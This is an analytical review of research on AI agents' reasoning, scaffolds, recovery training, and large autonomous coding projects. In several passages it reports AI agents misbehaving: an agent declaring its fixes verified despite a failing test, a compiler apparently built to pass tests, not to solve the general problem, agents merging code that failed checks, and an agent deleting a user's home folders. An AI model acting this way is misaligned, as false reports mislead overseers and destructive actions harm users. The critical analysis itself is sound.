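To study the reasoning itself, Ríos-García and colleagues converted just over 600 ReAct runs into graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each run and labelled the hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and commitments to an answer. It then drew arrows between them to show, for example, that a test addresses a hypothesis, that evidence contradicts a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis updates another.

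In the ion example, "silver" is a hypothesis, adding ammonia is a test, and the black solid is evidence. The judgment that silver can't form this solid contradicts the hypothesis, and an update arrow leads from "silver" to "mercury". If the agent sees the black solid and still answers "silver", the graph has a contradiction but no update.

The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns. In 68% of runs, the agent ignored at least one piece of evidence, meaning no arrow led from that evidence to a judgment or hypothesis. In 26%, the agent revised a hypothesis after evidence refuted it. The agent ran several independent tests of a single hypothesis in only 7% of runs.

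In one of the clearest cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out a molecule's structure. It proposed a molecule and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then submitted that same molecule as its final answer, explaining that simulations can contain errors. In another run, it obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, but guessed at structures without using the list.

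The patterns differed a great deal between models.

| Share of runs with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Never tested some claim | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Never revised any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
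| Tested one hypothesis in several ways | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Claude was the most successful model and also ignored evidence in the largest share of runs. It may have done so partly because it made more tool calls, which gave it more results to ignore. If an agent ignores 5% of its results, it will ignore at least one in 40% of runs with 10 results and in 72% of runs with 25. The 68% figure is therefore a poor measure of how carefully an agent treats evidence, and the share of results it ignores would be a better one.

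The 26% figure is a share of all runs, including those in which no contradiction arose. A run in which the agent's first hypothesis was right therefore counts as one without a revision, even though there was nothing to revise. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* misreads the figure as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output. Claude revised a hypothesis after refutation in 41% of runs and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%, so it may well have responded to most of the contradictions it recognised.

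### How reliable the graphs are

Some of the ignored evidence probably didn't matter. The labelling instructions count every tool result as evidence, so a list of files or a confirmation that a file was saved can count as ignored evidence if the agent has no reason to mention it again. The graphs don't distinguish these cases from ones where the agent overlooks the right answer in a list of candidates.

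The method may also label evidence as ignored when the agent did use it. Claude labelled runs in windows of 20 messages, with a new window starting every 15 messages, so two messages only six apart may never share a window. It was also instructed to leave out an arrow when uncertain. This helps avoid false arrows, but evidence counts as "ignored" when an arrow is missing, so a cautious labeller will find more ignored evidence.

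Three experts reviewed Claude's labels in 25 runs. They agreed with 95.7% of the labels and with one another 92.6% of the time. They appear to have judged only labels that were already in the graphs, so their agreement is good evidence that those labels were right but much weaker evidence that no arrows were missing.

The labelling model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the three models under study, and it may be better at following its own style of reasoning. Its labels didn't obviously favour its own runs, which had the most ignored evidence but also the most revisions after refutation. A second labelling model from another company would help to show whether either result depends on the labeller. The paper also reports these figures inconsistently. A passage in the appendix says that Claude and GPT-4o each ignored evidence in 88% of runs, and revised a hypothesis after refutation in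 only 4% and 1% respectively. These numbers may come from an earlier round of labelling.

A more basic problem is that the graphs cover only what an agent writes down. An agent could use a result without mentioning it, especially a model such as GPT-OSS-120B, which produces separate reasoning text before it answers. The written reasoning can also look better than the process that produced the answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati points out in the Science News article that models can write correct intermediate steps and reach a wrong answer, or write incorrect steps and reach a right one, and that models trained on nonsense steps can still get right answers.

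The strongest evidence against these doubts comes from a separate analysis that doesn't rely on a language model. Experts in each domain read 773 runs by Claude and GPT-4o, in both scaffolds, and marked behaviours at each step. They found 1,433 attempts to check a result and 276 places where the agent should have checked one but didn't. They marked only 176 cases of an agent recognising a dead end and changing its approach, against 1,465 of an agent repeating tool calls without taking in anything new. So these agents did check their work, but they rarely changed direction as a result. Only one expert marked each run, but the difference is too large for moderate disagreement about individual steps to remove it.

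Most of these behaviours varied more between models than between scaffolds, as in the regression. Planning was an exception for Claude, whose runs contained 240 explicit plans with ReAct and 34 with tool calling. ReAct may make the model plan more, or may only make it write its plans down.

### Continuing another agent's run

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether better reasoning in an agent's context would improve its results. They took tasks that an agent solved only some of the time and started new attempts from part of an earlier run. The agent received either the first one or two steps of that run or all but the last one or two. The software repeated the tool calls from those steps, so the state of the laboratory matched the conversation. The agent then continued as if the steps were its own.

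In workflow tasks, giving the agent just one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate above normal. In retrosynthesis and the hypothesis-driven tasks tested, early steps helped little or not at all, and the gains came only when the agent received nearly the whole run. The researchers take this as evidence that the weakness is in the model, because even good reasoning it was given didn't carry over to the rest of the task.

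But early steps may contain less useful information in some tasks than in others. An agent identifying ions might begin by checking its supplies and listing the candidates, which any agent would do, while the first steps of a workflow could already include choosing the right data or method. Workflow runs in some domains are also only half as long, so two steps are a larger part of the task. An agent that receives all but the last step of a successful run may have little left to do except state the answer. The experiment didn't include starting points in the middle, where a good hypothesis or a well-chosen test might have determined whether the agent succeeded.

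Failed runs had the opposite effect. When agents inherited nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less on the ion and molecular-structure tasks, but stayed at 40% or more when they trained a program to predict material properties. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that wrong reasoning anchors the agent. This fits Sinha and colleagues' finding that models do worse after a history of mistakes, and AgentRewind's better results when it removed a failed attempt from the conversation. In the ion task, however, repeating the failed run's experiments also uses up the sample, so some agents may have realised the mistake but had too little left to test another hypothesis. Giving agents the failed conversation with a fresh sample would separate the two explanations.

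### Reliability over repeated runs

In the same experiment, the researchers ran each task 15 times in each condition and used the results to calculate pass^k. In the hypothesis-driven domains, pass^k fell below 0.1 by the fourth attempt. When agents were given early steps from a successful run, pass^k still fell below 0.05 by the fourth to sixth attempt.

This reliability is poor for anyone relying on a single answer, but the choice of tasks explains much of the steep decline. The researchers selected tasks that the agent solved between 20% and 80% of the time, which excluded those it solved consistently. If success rates were spread evenly over that range and attempts were independent, pass^k would average 0.11 for four attempts and 0.05 for six. The reported decline is close to this, so no further explanation is needed, such as errors carrying over from one attempt to the next.

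The researchers suggest that low model confidence may explain the difference between domains. They could measure confidence only for GPT-OSS-120B, using the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it generated. The average log-probability was about −0.20 in workflow tasks and −0.27 in the harder group, or typical probabilities of 82% and 76% per token. The gap is small, and these tasks differ in many other ways.

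### Newer models

All three models in the study are now old. On Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a benchmark of 70 tasks from researchers' own work, GPT-6 Astra scores 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 63.3%. These scores show that agents can now complete many scientific workflows, but the benchmark grades only the result, so an agent could score well while ignoring evidence in the way Ríos-García and colleagues describe.

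Other studies of 2026 models test parts of the same claim. The most accurate models in *SIRIS* sometimes overreacted to the flaw they found, which is a different weakness from ignoring evidence. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents look more like those in the Corral study, since they settled on an approach early and didn't reconsider it.

*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) comes closer to testing reasoning separately from results. A coding agent had to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart, using data from a physics simulator. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model, and 4 of 8 with two other frontier models, the agent's result looked right but relied on incorrect reasoning that failed when conditions changed. The samples are too small to compare the models, but they include apparent successes with faulty reasoning that outcome grading can't detect.

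*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) provides evidence that agents can correct themselves in a different setting. Agents from 35 human-run laboratories spent twelve weeks publishing studies and reviewing one another's work. About two thirds of them ran on Claude models. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections in total, often within hours. Calculating a rate of revision would also require the number of mistaken claims that nobody corrected. These agents had reviewers, a public record and experiments they could rerun, all of which the agents in the Corral study lacked. If those conditions prompted the corrections, some of the discipline that Ríos-García and colleagues want to train into models could come from the system around the models.

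## Whether the limit lies in the model, the scaffold or the training

Researchers give three main answers to the question of what limits agents.

The Corral study (Ríos-García et al.) concluded that the limit lies in the underlying model, because models explained far more of the variation in success than scaffolds did. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang et al., 2026) argues that models can already do more than they usually show, and that better scaffolds would let them use this ability. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng et al., 2026) notes that agents often struggle to recover from errors in long runs, and trains a model on its own failures to improve recovery.

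These answers are partly compatible, because training changes the model and a scaffold can include a second trained model, as when Scout chose among finished attempts. The disagreement is over which change would help most, and whether failing agents lack an ability or have it but use it unreliably.

### Five scaffolds around one model

Hao and colleagues compared five leading open-source scaffolds on 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, all running GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, and the others solved between 102 and 119. Together, the scaffolds solved 184 different issues, but only 52 were solved by all five. The best scaffold therefore missed 37 issues that the same model solved with another scaffold. They conclude that much of what looks like a limit of the model is a limit of the scaffold.

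However, five runs of a single scaffold would also solve different sets of issues. Suppose a scaffold always solves 48 issues, has a 49% chance on each of 141 others, and never solves the remaining 111. It would solve about 117 per run, close to the average of the five real scaffolds. Over five runs, the expected numbers are

solved at least once = 48 + 141 × (1 − 0.51⁵) = 184

solved every time = 48 + 141 × 0.49⁵ = 52

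These counts match the reported ones, although the scaffold never changes. The example's numbers were chosen to fit, so they show only that chance could produce this much disagreement. But real agents vary this much too. In one test described below, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 57% of tasks in an average attempt and 71% at least once in four attempts, all in the same scaffold. That 14-point gain is larger than the 12 points Hao and colleagues got by combining five scaffolds.

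A fair test would compare the 184 issues with the number the best scaffold solves in five attempts, which Hao and colleagues don't report. The individual scores are better evidence for their view. In the example, a single run's score would typically vary by about six issues, so chance is unlikely to explain why the best scaffold solved 28 more than the next.

Some scaffold changes clearly let agents use an ability they already have. Agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes before submitting them, which left the grader with an empty patch. Hao and colleagues added a check before submission, and the pass rate rose by over 2%. The agents had already written the code, so they needed no new programming skill.

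### Models in their makers' scaffolds

A scaffold that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) built *AgencyBench*, a set of 32 scenarios in software development, research and tool use that take an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. They ran six models on ten of the scenarios, using their own scaffold and agent-building kits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The scores are percentages of the available credit.

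| Model | AgencyBench scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's scaffold, while GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 in OpenAI's. Li and colleagues call this a home-field advantage, but with only ten scenarios, almost all the evidence for it comes from Claude. The models' ranking also depends on the scaffold. Claude leads GPT-5.2 by 18 points in Anthropic's scaffold and trails it by 12 in OpenAI's.

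Differences between models account for 58% of the variance in these 18 scores, and the scaffolds' average effects account for 13%. The other 29% comes from chance and from how well particular models work with particular scaffolds. The regression in the Corral study had no term for this interaction between model and scaffold.

Li and colleagues suggest that Anthropic tuned Claude to its own tools and prompts, and that the developers of GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2 may also have trained their models for those tools and prompts. If so, part of the apparent scaffold effect comes from training.

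AgencyBench also provides evidence that the model matters. When an agent's work fell short, a simulated user listed the unmet requirements and explained why they were unmet. A further round of this feedback raised GPT-5.2's pass rate from 28% to 53%. Gemini 3 Pro started at the same rate but reached only 38%, and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 9%. All three had the same scaffold and the same kind of feedback, so the differences probably come from the models.

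In larger comparisons, too, the model tends to matter more than the scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents. Among models that ran in at least two scaffolds, and scaffolds that ran at least two models, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. Across all 166 runs the scaffold's share rose to 38%, but that figure is unreliable because most runs used a model and a scaffold that appeared in no other run. The split between the two therefore depended largely on the statistical assumptions.

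Some individual scaffold changes have much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. The gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. In HandsOffBench, a more developed scaffold raised the strongest model's score by only seven points. The bigger gaps are hard to interpret because public scaffolds differ in many ways at once, and one may be badly suited to the task.

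On scientific problems, *DeltaScience* (2026) found that changing the scaffold around Tencent's HY4 raised its score by 11 points, about twice the gain from changing the model. Time-outs explained only a small part of this, since the gain was still 8.6 points without the runs that timed out. But the models compared were HY4, its smaller Flash version and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With models that differed more in ability, changing the model could have mattered more than changing the scaffold.

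### Scaffolds that improve themselves

If the scaffold is the bottleneck, software might be able to improve it automatically. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with RiseHarness, a system that rewrites a scaffold while leaving the model unchanged. RiseHarness looks for tasks that an agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, and compares the successful runs with the failed ones. It then proposes a change to the scaffold, drawing on ideas from other scaffolds, and keeps the change if it raises the pass rate in repeated tests.

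In one failed run, GPT-6 Sol was repairing a scheduling service. A test showed that the service rejected the time "24:00", but the agent later said its fixes were verified. RiseHarness proposed keeping a record of failed checks and refusing to accept the work until those same checks passed.

The table gives results on the 100 terminal tasks used to develop the scaffolds, with four runs per task.

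| Model | Scaffold | Average pass rate | Solved in all four runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Terminus-2 | 50.3% | 39% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Sol | RiseHarness | 55.5% | 46% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Terminus-2 | 56.8% | 37% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | RiseHarness | 64.0% | 51% | 73% |

The new scaffolds made the models more consistent but hardly increased the number of tasks they could solve at least once. We would expect this if scaffolds mainly help models use abilities they already have, though an agent that fails a task four times may still be able to solve it. RiseHarness also makes this result more likely because it learns from tasks that the agent can already solve sometimes.

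On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used in development, the average pass rates of DeepSeek and GPT-6 Sol each rose by about three points. The paper's main table reports a 7.3-point gain for DeepSeek, but that figure is for a version chosen because it did best on this benchmark. The number of tasks GPT-6 Sol solved in all four runs rose by only one. GPT-6 Sol was less consistent with two rival self-improved scaffolds than with the original scaffold.

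The improvements were also specific to each model. DeepSeek's new scaffold required more evidence before accepting that a task was complete, while GPT-6 Sol's helped it recover interrupted sessions and see what had changed in its files. Each model did worse with the other's scaffold.

*ReCreate* improves scaffolds in a similar way, but uses a stronger model to rewrite them. Claude Opus 4.5 read GPT-5 mini's runs and edited its instructions, tools and memory. GPT-5 mini then averaged 66.2% across 13 sets of unseen tasks, compared with 60.6% for the best alternative method. When GPT-5 mini rewrote its own scaffold, it failed to beat human-designed ones in most domains. The improved scaffold may therefore have given GPT-5 mini some of Claude's knowledge as well as helping it use its own abilities.

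Neither comparison fully accounts for the computing power used to find a better scaffold. Each full test of a RiseHarness candidate takes 400 runs. Wang and colleagues note earlier calls for baselines that use the same amount of computing power, which would show whether extra attempts with the original scaffold work as well as searching for a better one.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

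The debate about training began with shorter problems. In 2025, Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more than Llama. Even before this training, Qwen often verified its work, backtracked from failing approaches and set subgoals, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these behaviours, reinforcement learning improved it about as much as Qwen, even if the examples reached wrong answers. Reinforcement learning seemed to strengthen behaviours a model already had, and a small amount of prior training could supply them.

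Yue and colleagues (2025) questioned whether reinforcement learning gives models any new ability. They found that trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but the original models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. On this view, training only makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Others replied that longer training extends what a model can solve.

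Agents seem to behave differently. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai and Shao, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on tool use gave agents an advantage that grew with the number of attempts. Training on demonstrations from the same data instead reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve. Zhai and Shao conclude that the agent's own exploration, rather than exposure to the data, produced the gain.

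*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the advantage on four kinds of task and found that training mainly improved what the model did after an error. The researchers put a model in the same intermediate state before and after training and scored its next action. The trained version did better in only 47% of states in a programming task and 43% in FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid while avoiding holes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the scored one, the trained version did better in 67% and 66% of states. After the inserted error, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model.

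Compounding errors may explain why this can look like a new ability. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the model has a 10% chance of making an error at each one. If it never repairs an error, it will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, so even 1,000 attempts will probably all fail. If training teaches it to repair 90% of its errors, it will succeed 37% of the time without making any fewer errors. It may have been able to make each of those repairs occasionally before training. On long tasks, it can therefore be hard to tell from pass@k whether training strengthened a weak behaviour or created a new one.

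Repairs also use up turns, so training helps less when the turn limit is tight. With the full number of turns and eight attempts, training raised a small model's success on FrozenLake from 62% to 72%. With only a quarter of the turns, training lowered it slightly, from 30% to 29%. Varying the turn limit during training raised that 29% to 38% without reducing success at the full number of turns. A benchmark with a tight limit could therefore show no benefit from training, or even a loss.

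Zhu and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which had already been instruction-tuned and trained to reason. Their results show that further training can help such models recover, but not which of the underlying behaviours came from pretraining, so the original question about pretrained models remains open.

### Training agents to recover

Other researchers have trained recovery directly. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used the household game ALFWorld, where a program can calculate the shortest way to finish from any position. The researchers found "pivotal mistakes", actions that lengthen this route or make the task impossible, in 72 of Qwen3-8B's failed runs. When the model replayed these runs from the mistake onward, it succeeded 8% of the time. Replacing the mistake with the right action raised success to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but supplying the right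 actions for the next two turns raised it to 58%.

Most of these mistakes could therefore be fixed, though perhaps not by an agent with only its own information. The program that supplied the right actions had access to the full state of the game, including objects the agent hadn't found.

A common method of training on a teacher's feedback cut the overall failure rate from 79% to 56%, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. Even after this training, the model gave the right action at the moment of the mistake a probability below 1%, so it would almost never try that action during reinforcement learning and be rewarded for it.

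He and colleagues instead had a larger model identify likely mistakes and name the right action at the mistake and for the next turn or two. The smaller model learned from these hints but did not see them at test time. Qwen3-8B's success on 274 held-out tasks rose from 21% to 93%, compared with 35% after standard reinforcement learning and 91% with the best alternative. The trained model also recovered from the 72 mistakes about nine times as often as it had before training. A version trained only to avoid mistakes recovered 27 percentage points less often, so practising recovery helped beyond learning to avoid mistakes.

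Part of the improvement came from the larger model's knowledge. When Qwen3-8B provided its own hints after seeing how each run ended, it still beat the alternatives trained that way, but scored 10 points lower on ALFWorld than with the larger teacher. Another model scored 3.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with the method, but a gain that small could be due to variation between runs.

*ReTerm* applies the idea to longer terminal tasks. Xie and colleagues saved the files and conversation from Qwen3.5-9B's failed runs and had a stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, continue from there. Qwen first learned from about 6,000 successful repairs. During reinforcement learning, it then tried to repair each of its own recent failures 16 times, with a reward for completing the task.

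| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Demonstrations of recovery only | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Recovery training | 34.8% |

The lead over standard reinforcement learning is only about six tasks out of 89. Scores also rose on benchmarks unlike the training tasks, such as spreadsheets (from 38% to 49%) and competition mathematics (from 22 to 28 of 30 problems). The mathematics problems have no environment that the agent could damage, so the training must have improved more than the agent's ability to repair files.

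Recovery training also doesn't require the model to notice that something is wrong. The prompt states that its previous attempt failed, so the model practises only diagnosis and repair. On Terminal-Bench, which gives no such warning, the trained agent recovered more often than the other versions from each of the five types of error that Xie and colleagues examined. But it recovered at most 32% of the time from each type except mistakes in using tools.

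### An experiment that could separate the answers

To compare the three explanations, researchers would need to run many models in many scaffolds, with several runs of each pair on the same tasks. They could then describe each score as

score = average + model effect + scaffold effect + pairing effect + run-to-run noise

The pairing effect captures cases like Claude's unusually large gain in Anthropic's scaffold. With only one run per pair, it can't be separated from noise. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out this design for medical tasks, with every model in every scaffold and repeated runs. It calculates the scaffold's share of the variance as

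(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

where SS_H is the variation due to scaffolds, SS_MH the variation due to pairings and SS_T the total. This gives the scaffold all the credit for a good match, though the model deserves it equally, so it helps that *MedicalHarness* also reports the pairing effect separately.

Researchers would include training in the comparison by running each model in every scaffold, before and after training. All the agents would need the same time and token budget, and the tests should preferably be repeated at several budget levels, since a tight limit can hide the benefits of recovery. The scaffolds should range from a simple loop to ones with separate planning and checking. The results should include score differences in points as well as shares of variance, because the shares depend on which models and scaffolds are tested.

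*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) comes close to separating the effects of the model and the scaffold. It ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%. These shares are small because most of the variance in single runs comes from the tasks and from chance. At success rates near 50%, they correspond to typical differences of about eight percentage points between models and three between scaffolds. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3, for example, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

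*ReTerm* comes closest to including training in the comparison, because Xie and colleagues ran the original and trained models in four scaffolds. Training raised the score by an average of 11 points, with gains of 7 to 15 depending on the scaffold. Averaged over the two models, the best and worst scaffolds differed by about six points. For this small model, training mattered more than the choice among four general-purpose scaffolds. The test doesn't include a scaffold developed for the model, like the ones RiseHarness produces, or a larger model that might need neither training nor such a scaffold.

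## Recovery in everyday use

Most agents in the experiments so far worked in sealed environments, where nobody needed the files they damaged. In everyday use, agents can damage files that people need, and products offer tools for repairing the damage, such as an undo command or a saved checkpoint. Evidence on how well these tools work comes from bug reports, companies' accounts of large projects and usage data. All three sources are biased, but not all in the same direction.

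### Fifty agent systems

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched public sources for cases where people had relied on such tools in real work. The study covers 26 coding agents, 12 platforms for running agents over long periods and 12 research systems. Hapuarachchi fixed the search and grading rules before collecting any data, and looked for eight mechanisms:

- resuming from a checkpoint
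- retrying a failed call or timing it out
- rolling back the agent's own changes
- compensation, which means reversing an effect in an outside system, such as refunding a duplicate payment
- checks that work must pass before the agent continues
- human approval or interruption
- sandboxes that limit what the agent can reach
- logs detailed enough to help with a repair

Some of these, such as approval and sandboxes, mainly prevent damage, so "recovery" in the study covers more than completing a task correctly after a mistake.

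The study found 128 reports of a recovery mechanism in real use, all from the coding agents and platforms. The run recovered fully in 19 and partially in 54, the mechanism failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in only one of 27 reports. Typically, either users had to delete old lock files by hand before resuming, or the session came back without its settings. Rollback led to full recovery in only one of 15 reports. When one user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved work. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

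Human approval had mixed results, with seven full recoveries and nine failures in 22 reports. Some users stopped an agent that was stuck in a loop. But a user of Google's Gemini CLI clicked "allow always" on a stuck installation, and the agent then deleted their home folders. Logs had the best results, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair the damage themselves.

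None of the products offered compensation for an agent's actions in outside systems. It had been tested in three of the 12 research systems, but 11 of the 12 had no public record of use outside benchmarks. A user whose agent charges a customer twice, as in *UndoBench*, therefore has to arrange the refund some other way.

### Why these are not failure rates

Only 15% of the reports describe full recovery, but the mechanisms may work far more often than that. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was on GitHub's issue trackers, where people go when something breaks. Suppose people use an undo command 10,000 times and it works 99% of the time. If they report one in ten of the 100 failures and one in 10,000 of the successes, they will file ten reports of failure and about one of success, and counting those reports would give a success rate of about 9%.

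Hapuarachchi also recorded only one outcome for each mechanism in each product, so the 128 reports don't show how many incidents occurred. The 27 reports about checkpoints, for example, represent 27 products. A product whose checkpoints had failed hundreds of users would count the same as one with a single complaint.

Comparisons between mechanisms are probably biased too. People rarely report a session that resumed normally, while they tend to mention a log when it helped them solve a problem. Classifying the outcomes also took judgement. Two language models graded the evidence separately, and in 35 cases they agreed that someone had used the mechanism but disagreed about the outcome. Hapuarachchi, the only human grader, then checked every final label.

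The study is therefore much better evidence of how recovery fails than of how often it fails. The Aider and Kilo Code cases, for example, show that an undo command can restore too much or too little when the agent isn't the only one editing the files.

### A compiler built in two weeks

Companies' accounts of large projects have the opposite bias, since companies are more likely to write about projects that worked. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by the Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes one of the best-documented examples. A compiler translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines of code and can compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

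The agents wrote all of the compiler's code and mostly chose their own tasks, though Carlini gave some of them particular jobs, such as merging duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. Carlini worked mostly on the environment, finding test suites, writing programs to check the results, and adding tests after seeing what the agents got wrong. The test software printed only a few lines to avoid filling the context window. It could also run a small sample of the tests, because agents would otherwise spend hours on the full set. Each session started with an empty conversation, but the agent had notes from earlier sessions, including lists of failed approaches.

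The agents got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. With earlier tests, each agent could work on a different failure. The kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, a compiler known to work, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the second group of files, and the agents could narrow it down further. Eventually their compiler could compile every file.

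The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the code it produces runs more slowly than code from GCC with all optimizations turned off. Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke existing features. Carlini added automatic tests on every change, but could not fully solve the problem.

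Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, inspected the code independently. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls it a competent textbook implementation, comparable to an early version by a strong team of undergraduates. However, several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than solve the general problem, and he expects the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in the tests. The agents had no internet access, but Lattner notes that their training data evidently included GCC and similar compilers. The project is therefore better evidence of long, organised execution than of original design.

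### A browser that didn't compile

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, announced that its agents had spent about a week building a web browser with over a million lines of code. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), the blogger embedding-shapes reports that an attempt to build the browser stopped with 34 errors, and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. The agents had also merged changes that failed the project's automatic checks.

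Cursor fixed the build within days. Willison then followed the new instructions and got a working browser (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). It displayed Google's home page and Willison's site legibly, with some obvious glitches.

Wilson Lin, the engineer in charge, explained the broken versions in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). At the peak, about 2,000 agents were saving thousands of changes an hour, and requiring every version to compile would have slowed them all down. Lin therefore let them introduce small errors, which other agents usually fixed a few changes later. At 1,000 changes an hour, the last 100 versions would cover only six minutes, so the blogger's finding doesn't contradict this explanation. But if new errors appear as fast as agents fix old ones, the whole program may not work until someone stops the new work and finishes the repairs.

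People could stop the agents during a run but not steer them. The agents got feedback from the official web standards, the Rust compiler, and screenshots that they compared with correct images. The goal was a browser built from scratch, but the agents chose on their own to use some outside libraries, including one that lays out parts of a page. They had turned JavaScript off because their own JavaScript engine wasn't ready. Oliver Medhurst, a former Mozilla engineer, said in The Register's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* that it was impressive that the browser worked at all, but that it was "definitely not a good browser engine".

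Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, writes that the browser and the compiler "didn't work" and that their makers didn't notice. That is too strong, since the compiler can build Linux and the browser ran once Cursor had repaired it. Gorman's broader warning, that an unattended agent may have failed without anyone realising, fits the browser's first release quite well.

### The human share of autonomous projects

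Later projects also depended on people, even when agents wrote all the code. In July 2026 the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, described using Claude to rewrite it in another programming language in 11 days. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he began with detailed rules for translating the code. He tried them on three of the 1,448 files and had Claude criticise the result in separate sessions before dividing the work among 64 agents. Bun's existing tests could check the new version because they were written in a third language. In an account quoted by Willison (2026), the creator said he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and correcting their instructions.

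OpenAI had a similar experience with a product that contains no hand-written code. The company blames its slow early progress on an underspecified environment rather than on its Codex agent, and the engineers' main job became giving the agent the tools and structure it needed. On a smaller project, the operator of an agent system called Mika counted about 55 interventions in two and a half days, or nearly one an hour. These included granting permissions, fixing infrastructure and correcting the main agent when it was wrong, but none involved writing the platform's code.

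Other accounts are more open to selection bias. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* lists runs of 25 to 52 hours and quotes satisfied customers. It also reports that developers accepted the long-running agents' changes about as often as other agents' much smaller ones. This comparison is more useful than the quotes because it isn't limited to the best runs. But a person approved each plan before work began, and accepted code can still be faulty. Carlini's account is less selective than most, since it reports that earlier Claude models failed at the same project.

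Suppose 40 teams each give an agent a week-long project and it succeeds on four of them. Readers might see four success stories on company blogs and 30 complaints in issue trackers. They could not work out the 10% success rate from either, because they would not know how many teams had tried.

Independent testing avoids part of this problem. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) fed large numbers of unusual inputs to ten small utility programs and to agent-written versions of them. It found 19 distinct faults in the existing programs and five in the agents' versions. The test detects only crashes and hangs, not wrong output, and these programs are tiny compared with a browser. The results still suggest that agent-written code isn't always less robust than the code people already use.

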